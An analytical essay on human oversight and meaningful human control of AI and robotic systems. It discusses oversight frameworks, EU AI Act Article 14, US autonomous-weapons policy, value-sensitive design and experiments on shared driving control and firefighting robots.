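*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The framework separates the task layer, where people and AI do the work, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. In the paper's example, an AI system marks possible bleeding on head scans. The radiologist who uses the system to make a diagnosis belongs to the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who checks whether the system's accuracy is declining belong to the oversight layer.

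One person can have a role in both layers, but the distinction requires a hospital to specify which role she has and when. Otherwise, the hospital might count the diagnosing radiologist as its human oversight, even though nobody checks whether she simply follows the system's marks. The oversight layer may itself need one person to correct individual reports in real time, another to retrain a system whose errors form a pattern, and a compliance officer to enforce the rules.

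Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can be effective:

- **Handover:** a person takes over safely when the system fails or reaches its limits.
- **Error detection:** a person notices bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
- **Synergy:** a person overrides the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, so that the pair does better than either would separately.

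A person can catch most of an AI's errors and still make the final results less accurate. Suppose the AI reads 1,000 scans for bleeding and gets 50 wrong. A radiologist corrects 30 of those errors but also overrules 40 of the 950 correct readings, so the final total is 60 wrong readings instead of 50. Her work may still be worthwhile if the errors she corrects are missed bleeds and the ones she adds are only false alarms. A hospital that records only the errors she catches would not detect this trade-off.

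The framework comes with a template on which an organisation records who monitors what, with which tools and how much authority. Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this usefully revealed that two official overseers might each leave the job to the other. But Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces harm, and they did not measure harm in these exercises. They also accept that nobody may be able to supervise many interacting agents in real time, in which case people would have to set limits beforehand, as in anticipatory oversight.

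### Tools or teammates

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, recommends combining high automation with high human control for most complex tasks. Exceptions include airbags, which must act before anyone could intervene, and learning the piano, where people want to do the work themselves. He also warns against too much automation, as in Boeing's MCAS, and too much human control. For example, a sensor in the landing gear prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air.

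Shneiderman insists that "computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He argues that designers who stop imitating human partners will make better use of what computers do differently, such as processing data from many sensors and filling a display with information. He also thinks treating the machine as a tool makes it clearer that people are responsible for what it does. He supports these claims with examples rather than experiments.

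Driverless taxis are a difficult case for him. In 2020 he expected that cars in which passengers could sleep might be more than a decade away, and he favoured gradual improvements to ordinary cars, along with supervision from regional centres. Waymo's cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though passengers have almost no control over the driving. His framework allows for this, because it lets computers take over more of a task as its setting becomes standardised. But this makes the advice to keep human control high depend on how well the machine performs, so designers have to keep checking whether it still applies.

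The phrase "co-active partners" in Shneiderman's remark refers to coactive design, a method that Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues set out in 2014. They argue that people and even very capable machines depend on each other, so engineers should design for that interdependence. Shneiderman also rejects the idea that more autonomy is always better, and he cites Bradshaw's criticism of it with approval.

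Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, takes a middle position, accepting AI as a potential collaborator provided that people keep the leading role and the final decision. This would satisfy much of Shneiderman's concern about control, but it leaves open whether calling a machine a "collaborator" leads people to trust it too much. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same robotic arm, describing it to one as a tool and to the other as a teammate, and counting how many of the arm's errors each group fails to correct.

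### Interdependence analysis of one task

Johnson and Bradshaw's method is useful whichever word a designer prefers. The designer breaks a task into steps and records who could do each one, how reliably, and who could help. Each possible form of help then creates requirements. The parties must be able to observe what matters about each other, predict what the other will do, and direct each other's actions. For a wheelchair user fetching a cup with her robotic arm, part of the analysis might look like this:

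| Step | Who can do it | Who can help | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a cup | The user | The arm, by marking cups within reach | She sees the marks, and the arm registers her choice | She knows which cup it will fetch | She can change her choice |
| Find the cup | The arm, unless the cup is glass | The user, by tapping it on a screen | She sees which objects the arm has found | She knows that it tends to miss glass | She can add an object |
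| Reach for it | Either, though she is slower | Each can correct the other | She sees the arm's target, and the arm registers her pushes | She foresees its path, and it estimates her goal | She can push the hand off its path, and it can resist a push into a vase |
| Lift it | The arm, but the cup may slip | The user, by watching the grip | She sees how firm the grip is | She knows when the lift will start | She can stop the lift |

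A designer who assigned each step to whichever party does it better would give the second step entirely to the arm. The table shows that a single tap from the user could make the arm more reliable. She can help when the arm can't work alone, but she doesn't have to tap every cup, which would be the kind of leftover job that Licklider associated with failed automation.

An engineer can also run tests based on the last three columns. She can put a glass on the table, for instance, and see whether users notice when the arm misses it. If most don't, the display fails the requirement.

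The method depends on honest entries in the second column. If the designer believes that the arm finds every cup, the table gives no reason to provide the tap. The method works better for weaknesses that somebody already suspects. Boeing knew that pilots might have to counteract MCAS, so a table like this would have shown that they needed to know about it.

Johnson and Bradshaw's team used the approach to prepare for a 2013 contest in simulated disaster response, and won. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest. The result shows that a strong team found the approach practical, but not how the team would have done without it.

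### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Designers can ignore a guideline, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as software that analyses job applicants' CVs, marks exams or assesses loan applications. Most of its duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and some on the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's online guide, *Article 14*, sums up the overseers' abilities as monitoring, interpreting and overriding the system. The table paraphrases the clauses adopted in 2024 and adds what an engineer could check.

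| Clause | Requirement | What an engineer could verify |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | That the controls exist. "Effectively" needs a trial with planted errors |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | Little, until somebody lists the risks |
| 14(3) | Measures suit the risk, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in, specifies them for the deployer, or both | That each measure exists, not that it is enough |
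| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | How many planted faults they find |
| 14(4)(b) | They can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system | How often they follow advice known to be wrong |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret its output correctly | Whether they can explain sample outputs |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | That an override works and takes effect |
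| 14(4)(e) | They can intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | Whether it stops, how fast and in what state |
| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses | That the log contains two confirmations |

The clauses about overriding and stopping are the easiest to verify. An engineer can reverse a job applicant's rejection and check whether the application returns to the shortlist. The software may already have emailed the applicant, though, so the decision may not be fully reversed. Stopping a moving machine also requires judging what counts as a safe state, and the Cruise taxi dragged a woman because it was programmed to reach one.

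The clause on over-reliance is harder to test. A company could try to satisfy it with a slide in a training course, but people who know about complacency can still miss a machine's failures. Measuring how often they follow bad advice would be more informative. However, the article does not specify how many errors effective oversight may miss, and reviewers in the approval experiment let some forbidden actions through even with the best display. Two confirmations in a log have a similar weakness, since the second person may simply trust the first.

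An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, more specifically recommends built-in limits that the system cannot override, where appropriate. An engineer could test such a limit by giving a purchasing agent a spending cap and trying every way she can think of to make it spend more. Even if all her attempts fail, someone else might find a way she missed.

Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of more than a year, as Euronews (2025) reported. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, then amended the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, a copy of the text kept by a non-profit organisation, gives the new dates:

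- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Many robots count as machinery, and the amendment moves the high-risk requirements for them into the EU's separate machinery rules. The Commission still has to write the details, which should also apply by 2 August 2028.

The law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* that the delay is meant to leave time for technical standards. These standards could add what the article lacks, such as a procedure for planting errors and a minimum share of them that overseers must catch. Gaube and colleagues warn that this will be difficult, because effective oversight depends on an organisation's staffing and incentives as well as its software. A standard that covered only the software could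 certify a system with a working override button even if employees had no time to use it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department kept the phrase when it revised the directive in 2023.

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) explain in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that the United States avoided the word "control" because it suggested that a weapon would need constant human input. In international talks, American delegates described an operator who reflexively approves every strike a weapon recommends. Such an operator might control the weapon completely while exercising hardly any judgement. This is a good objection to rules that only require a person to press a button, and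 the approval experiments support it.

The delegates added that automation can put human judgement into practice. A commander might, for example, decide carefully where and when to use a weapon that then selects its own targets. But "appropriate" does not specify how much she must know about those targets, or how long her decision remains valid as the situation changes. Officials can adapt the phrase to very different weapons, but that flexibility also makes it hard to violate.

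Other parts of the 2012 directive are easier to verify. It requires realistic testing, and a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operator intended should request further instructions or break off the attack. An engineer could simulate an attack, move a bus into the target area after launch, and observe how the weapon responds. This kind of test could not show whether the commander's original judgement was sufficient.

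Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on confidence in how the machine will perform. In its 2018 guidance on driverless cars, the US Department of Transportation no longer assumed that a person must be in control, although some states still required safety drivers. It is understandable that the department responsible for weapons takes a different approach. If a driverless car proves safer than a human driver, that is a strong reason to let it drive, but someone who believes that a person should decide whether to kill may hold that view however accurate the weapon is.

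## Testing philosophical requirements in design projects

Engineers can't build "autonomy" or "meaningful control" until somebody decides what those words require of a particular machine. Designers might use a philosophical theory to:

- rule out a design;
- decide what to measure;
- identify who must answer for the system;
- choose between two workable designs.

Researchers have tried to apply philosophical ideas to care robots, cars, firefighting robots and weapons. Their projects suggest that the ideas help much more with some systems than with others.

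### From a value to a design requirement

Value-sensitive design is a method for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman and her colleagues, who developed it, define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Designers using the method identify whom the system will affect and which values are at stake. They then study what those people think and do, and examine how particular features would support or hinder the values.

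The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a three-level hierarchy for translating values into something engineers can build. Values are at the top, norms that prescribe or forbid actions are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. Each lower level exists for the sake of the one above it. But designers cannot deduce a norm from a value or a requirement from a norm, so two careful teams can start from the same value and build different products.

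In *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues (2021) applied the method to PHAROS 2.0, a robot that helps older people exercise at home. The robot describes exercises, uses a camera to recognise and assess the person's movements, recommends workouts and reports to medical staff. A ladder for its recommendations might start from the user's autonomy. The norm and the first requirement below adapt examples from *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from IoF2020, a European farming-technology project.

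| Rung | For the exercise robot | What the designer still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The user's autonomy | Whether autonomy or health comes first when she doesn't feel like exercising |
| Norm | Do not steer her decisions | Whether to adopt a different norm, such as "help her keep to goals she has set" |
| Requirement | Show several workouts with the pros and cons of each | How many to show, in what order, and whether "nothing today" is an option |
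| Requirement | Let her decide what the medical staff see | Whether to make an exception for a fall |

The choice of norm alone can change how a robot behaves. A robot that must not steer its user says nothing when she skips a day, while one that must help her keep to her goals reminds her the next morning. A designer could defend either robot as respecting her autonomy.

Designers also have to rank the values. Umbrello and colleagues suggest that at home, privacy and safety may matter more than human contact and trust, because patients and their carers already trust each other. That may be true of many homes, but someone whose only regular visitor was the exercise instructor might put human contact first.

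The ranking can also depend on whom the designers ask. For *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, researchers interviewed 25 nurses and medical workers and 22 care workers, and assumed that older adults would share their families' goals. If a woman wants privacy but her daughter wants a camera in every room, that assumption keeps designers from considering the conflict.

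Critics say that value-sensitive design offers no clear way to distinguish moral values from preferences, because it does not commit designers to any ethical theory. The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe therefore added four values from the ethics of care: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* notes that this approach appears to assume that the four values and a detailed study of the setting will resolve any conflict. They may not, because the four values can themselves conflict. For example, attentiveness is a reason to use a camera that detects when the user is in pain, but responsiveness is a reason to switch it off when she asks.

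### Measuring meaningful human control in a simulator

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues described four properties that a system needs to be under meaningful human control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) used these properties to design a driving experiment at Delft University of Technology. Cavalcante Siebert was also on this team.

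The 24 drivers were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. They wore virtual-reality headsets and held a motorised steering wheel. They had no control over the pedals, and the car travelled at a constant 50 km/h along a two-way country road. They had to overtake slower vehicles without hitting oncoming traffic. Each person drove once without automation, four times with shared control and four times with traded control. In the traded mode, the motor steered until the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, which gave the driver full control. One second after the driver stopped pushing, the motor gradually took over again.

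At some point in every automated drive, the car headed for a motorcyclist as though its sensors had missed the rider. It gave no warning, and only the driver could prevent the collision. The researchers had told drivers beforehand that the automation might misjudge objects and that they would need to intervene.

After each drive, people rated statements from 1 to 10. George and colleagues had predicted which behaviour would accompany high ratings.

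| Property | What drivers rated | Behaviour expected with high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operating domain | Nothing, because it was the same in both modes | None |
| Compatible models | Whether the car understood their intentions | Less steering conflict, fewer takeovers |
| Compatible models | Whether they understood the car | Less conflict, fewer steering reversals |
| Compatible models | Whether they and the car worked towards the same goal | Less conflict, less forceful steering, fewer reversals and takeovers |
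| Ability and authority | Whether they had sufficient control | Faster reactions, less forceful steering, fewer reversals, a smoother path, more time before a possible collision |
| Link to a responsible person | Whether they felt responsible | More takeovers, a path further from the one the car had planned |

Steering conflict means the driver and the motor pushed in opposite directions. George and colleagues acknowledge that each question covers only part of the property it tests. The responsibility question, for example, covers whether drivers were aware of their responsibility, but not whether an investigator could later trace a crash to somebody's decision.

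Four of the eight predicted differences between the modes appeared. With shared control, drivers reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations faster. They also took over more often, never had to steer as forcefully, and had more time left before a possible collision. The researchers found no clear difference in steering conflict, steering reversals, smoothness or distance from the planned path.

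Part of the difference in reaction times may come from how the researchers measured them. Under shared control, reaction time ended when the driver began to push against the motor, while under traded control it ended when the driver's push took control from the motor. The researchers also counted takeovers differently in the two modes. The time before a possible collision is a fairer comparison because they defined it the same way in both. Shared control did better on that measure too, but by a smaller margin of 0.35 standard deviations.

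Only one of the 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour held. The more the driver and the motor steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (p = 0.001). Drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control (p = 0.014), which is the opposite of what was predicted. The first result would survive a standard correction for running 15 tests, but the second wouldn't, so it should be checked in another experiment.

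Drivers who felt in control may have become complacent. George and colleagues doubt this because drivers reacted faster and felt more in control with shared control than with traded control. But their analysis already accounted for the difference between modes, and within either mode a confident driver might still watch less closely. They also suggest that people who react late must make larger corrections, which may make them feel more in control. Under either explanation, a designer who relied on drivers' ratings could choose a car whose drivers respond too late.

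The finding about feeling understood needs similar care, because the car followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to its driver. Drivers felt more understood when the motor opposed them less. A manufacturer might therefore raise this rating by weakening the motor, without making the car more responsive to the driver's reasons.

Drivers felt highly responsible in both modes, even though the car's design made it harder for them to prevent a collision. George and colleagues think that telling drivers about their role beforehand was enough to make them feel responsible. They relate this to earlier research in which people blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. A company could persuade a driver to accept responsibility without giving her the means to fulfil it, which would make her a moral crumple zone.

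In further comparisons that George and colleagues had not predicted, drivers rated shared control higher than traded control for control, cooperation, safety and trust. However, both modes were deliberately simple, and the traded-control car had no alarm to signal that the driver should take over. George and colleagues present their results as early evidence for a way of evaluating cars, so the study does not settle whether shared control is better in general.

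### Tesla drivers' reasons and feelings

Feelings and control can also come apart in real cars. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 people who used a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which drivers still had to supervise. They searched the transcripts for comments about safety or trust near comments about acceleration, braking or lanes. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which they treated as tracking the driver's reasons. Adding up their counts for the different driving tasks gives:

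| What the driver said | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted. But about a quarter of the comments in which drivers felt safe also described such a failure. Some felt safe because they could quickly correct the car. One driver nearly always kept a foot on the accelerator in case it braked suddenly.

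Other drivers thought the car made better decisions than they did. One described it moving into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. In Veluwenkamp's terms, the car responded to a fact that favoured changing lanes (a normative reason), but not to what the driver believed at the time (a motivating reason). A researcher therefore has to decide which kind of reason matters before judging whether this is a failure of tracking.

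Tracking and feelings of safety are probably less closely related than the interviews suggest, because the researchers judged both from the same remarks. A driver who complains that the car braked too hard is likely to say both that it did the wrong thing and that it felt unsafe. The drivers had also chosen to test unfinished software, so they may have been unusually tolerant of its mistakes.

### A firefighting robot and team design patterns

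Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, looked for ways to measure actual control. They considered a robot that would search burning buildings, make routine decisions itself and pass its operator morally sensitive ones, such as whether to protect firefighters if that means leaving a victim behind. The robot could mistake a sensitive decision for a routine one, so the operator would have to notice the mistake and take over the decision.

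The proposed hit rate is the share of these mistakes that the operator corrects. If the robot wrongly keeps ten sensitive decisions and the operator takes back seven, the hit rate is 70%. The researchers discussed this and other measures with five experts for about an hour and a half, but did not test them on operators.

All five experts thought that misses caused by overload indicated a lack of meaningful control. Two considered unnecessary interventions much less important, which makes sense if control is the only concern. But a designer would also need to count unnecessary interventions, because an operator who took back every decision would have a perfect hit rate and get no help from the robot.

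Most of the experts also valued an existing scoring method, called the cascade approach, for judging whether responsibility can be traced to a person. It scores four things in order:

1. how much operational control somebody or something exerts;
2. how involved the operator is;
3. how well she can understand and interact with the robot;
4. how well she understands her moral responsibility for it.

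No score may exceed the one before it. An overloaded operator might score 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator's final score is lower, but she may be easier to help, since her only problem could be that the robot sends too many messages. The experts therefore recommended looking at all four scores. They also opposed a pass mark, because the scores are subjective and designers should aim as high as possible. The method is therefore useful for improving a robot, but a fire service would still have to decide when the robot was good enough to use.

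People may also feel less responsible when they do not see the results of a decision quickly. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, domain experts working with an AI agent on a simulated task felt less control and responsibility when consequences emerged much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, but called them useful afterwards.

Verhagen and colleagues described their division of work as a team design pattern, a reusable plan that states who does what, what each party needs and what could go wrong. *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* had proposed such patterns as a common language for the different disciplines that work on moral decisions by machines. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, then set out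 five patterns for military systems. Van Diggelen works at TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation. The first four patterns differ in what people must understand:

| Pattern | What people must understand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | The current situation | One person flies a small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time control | The current situation, as a team | A pilot, a sensor operator and others control a Reaper drone |
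| Prior control | Morally important situations that may arise later | A Harpy weapon searches for a specified type of radar and attacks it |
| Goal-based control | Future situations, and how the system turns a goal into actions | A navigation system plans a route to a chosen destination |

The patterns can lead to specific design requirements. The Harpy searches for at most two hours, so the person who launches it only has to predict the situation that far ahead. Van Diggelen and colleagues also hold that prior control works only in predictable surroundings, which is a reason not to use such a weapon in a city.

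They do not say how predictable the surroundings must be. In one example, somebody plans a drone's route to avoid a village's sacred buildings, but the drone could still meet a funeral procession. They say this would reveal a failure of foresight that could mean a loss of meaningful control. That can explain a failure after the flight, but the person approving the flight needs to know beforehand how likely such surprises are and how many are acceptable.

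### Heidegger and the faulty mouse

Heidegger argued that people using a working tool focus on their task, and notice the tool when it fails. Dotov, Nie and Chemero tested this with a computer mouse in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* (2010). Six students used the mouse to keep an escaping dot inside an area on a screen while counting backwards by threes. About 30 seconds into each one-minute trial, the pointer jumped around for three seconds before returning to normal.

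The researchers tracked each student's hand and analysed how its acceleration varied. They added up the measurements into a running total, divided it into windows of n measurements and removed the straight-line trend from each window. They then calculated the typical size of the remaining fluctuations, F(n), and repeated this for different window lengths to estimate α in

F(n) ∝ n^α

An α of 0.5 means the variations are unrelated over time, like white noise. Higher values mean they stay correlated for longer, and α = 1 corresponds to pink noise. Dotov and colleagues treated values above 0.5 as a sign that the hand and mouse were working as one system. α was clearly above 0.5 while the mouse worked, fell during the fault, and then recovered. It stayed slightly above 0.5 even during the fault, so the researchers did not find the sharp break they had hoped for.

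In a second experiment, the fault lasted six seconds, and Dotov and colleagues recorded how fast people counted. The nine people in the analysis slowed down during the fault and recovered afterwards. The researchers left out two others who had stopped counting and forgotten to start again, although these two may have shown the strongest effect.

The results are consistent with Heidegger's account, but a psychologist who had never read him would also expect people to count more slowly when steering became harder. Dotov and colleagues admit that they measured attention only indirectly. Still, an engineer could adapt the second experiment by asking wheelchair users to count while they steer a robotic arm and noting when their counting slows. This could show when the arm requires attention, but the engineer would need other grounds for judging whether it should.

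### What designers can get from a theory

**Ruling out a design** works best when something essential is completely missing. A designer can reject prior control where nobody can foresee what the machine will meet, or a supervisor's job that leaves no time to intervene. Most designs are less clear-cut because people have some foresight and some time. In those cases, a theory can show what is lacking, but somebody still has to decide how much foresight or time is enough.

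Philosophical requirements have been most useful in these projects for deciding what to measure. For example, the hit rate reflects the moral decisions that an operator fails to notice, which an average reaction time could miss. But a theory does not guarantee a good measure, as the failed predictions in the Delft experiment show. A more direct test, similar to changing the secretary agent's agenda, would be to have half the drivers tell the car to leave extra room for motorcyclists and see whether it moved over. The Delft car would fail this test, however highly its drivers rated it, because its path was fixed.

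**Identifying who must answer** is also a good use of a theory, because people's impressions of responsibility can depend on details of the interface. In *Don't blame me* (2026), changing the actions that a human overseer could select affected how much responsibility participants attributed to the overseer and the system, but had no significant effect on how much they attributed to the developer. A company should not be able to reduce what it owes people by redesigning an interface. Under the tracing condition, the person who must answer is instead someone who understood the system and accepted responsibility for it. This can still leave several candidates. One expert in the firefighting discussion asked whether responsibility should pass to the designer if an operator could not have known that she needed to act.

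Theories help least when designers must choose between workable designs. The ladder supports both an exercise robot that sends reminders and one that does not. In the Delft experiment, measurements favoured shared control, but the four properties did not predict this result. If shared control had made drivers react faster but exhausted them, the properties would not have shown how much tiredness was worth accepting.

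Defenders can reply that a theory is meant to frame such choices and leave them to the people involved. Van de Poel's ladder shows where each judgement enters, so a patient or nurse can dispute it before anyone builds the robot. Different theories may also help designers notice different things. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) found that ethical theories encouraged different perspectives on the same technology, and recommended using more than one.

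A theory need not choose which reminders a robot gives. One older person may welcome them and another may find them insulting, so a theory that gave the same answer for both would be less useful. But if the theory leaves the choice open, a manufacturer cannot justify its robot merely by saying the design came from the value of autonomy. It also has to explain who chose the norm, whom they consulted and why they rejected the alternatives.

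Researchers could separately test whether such framing leads to better products. According to the 2024 paper *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, no known empirical study had followed van Wynsberghe's method for care robots. Researchers could give several design teams the same brief, have half use the method, and let older people live with the resulting robots without telling them which teams had used it.
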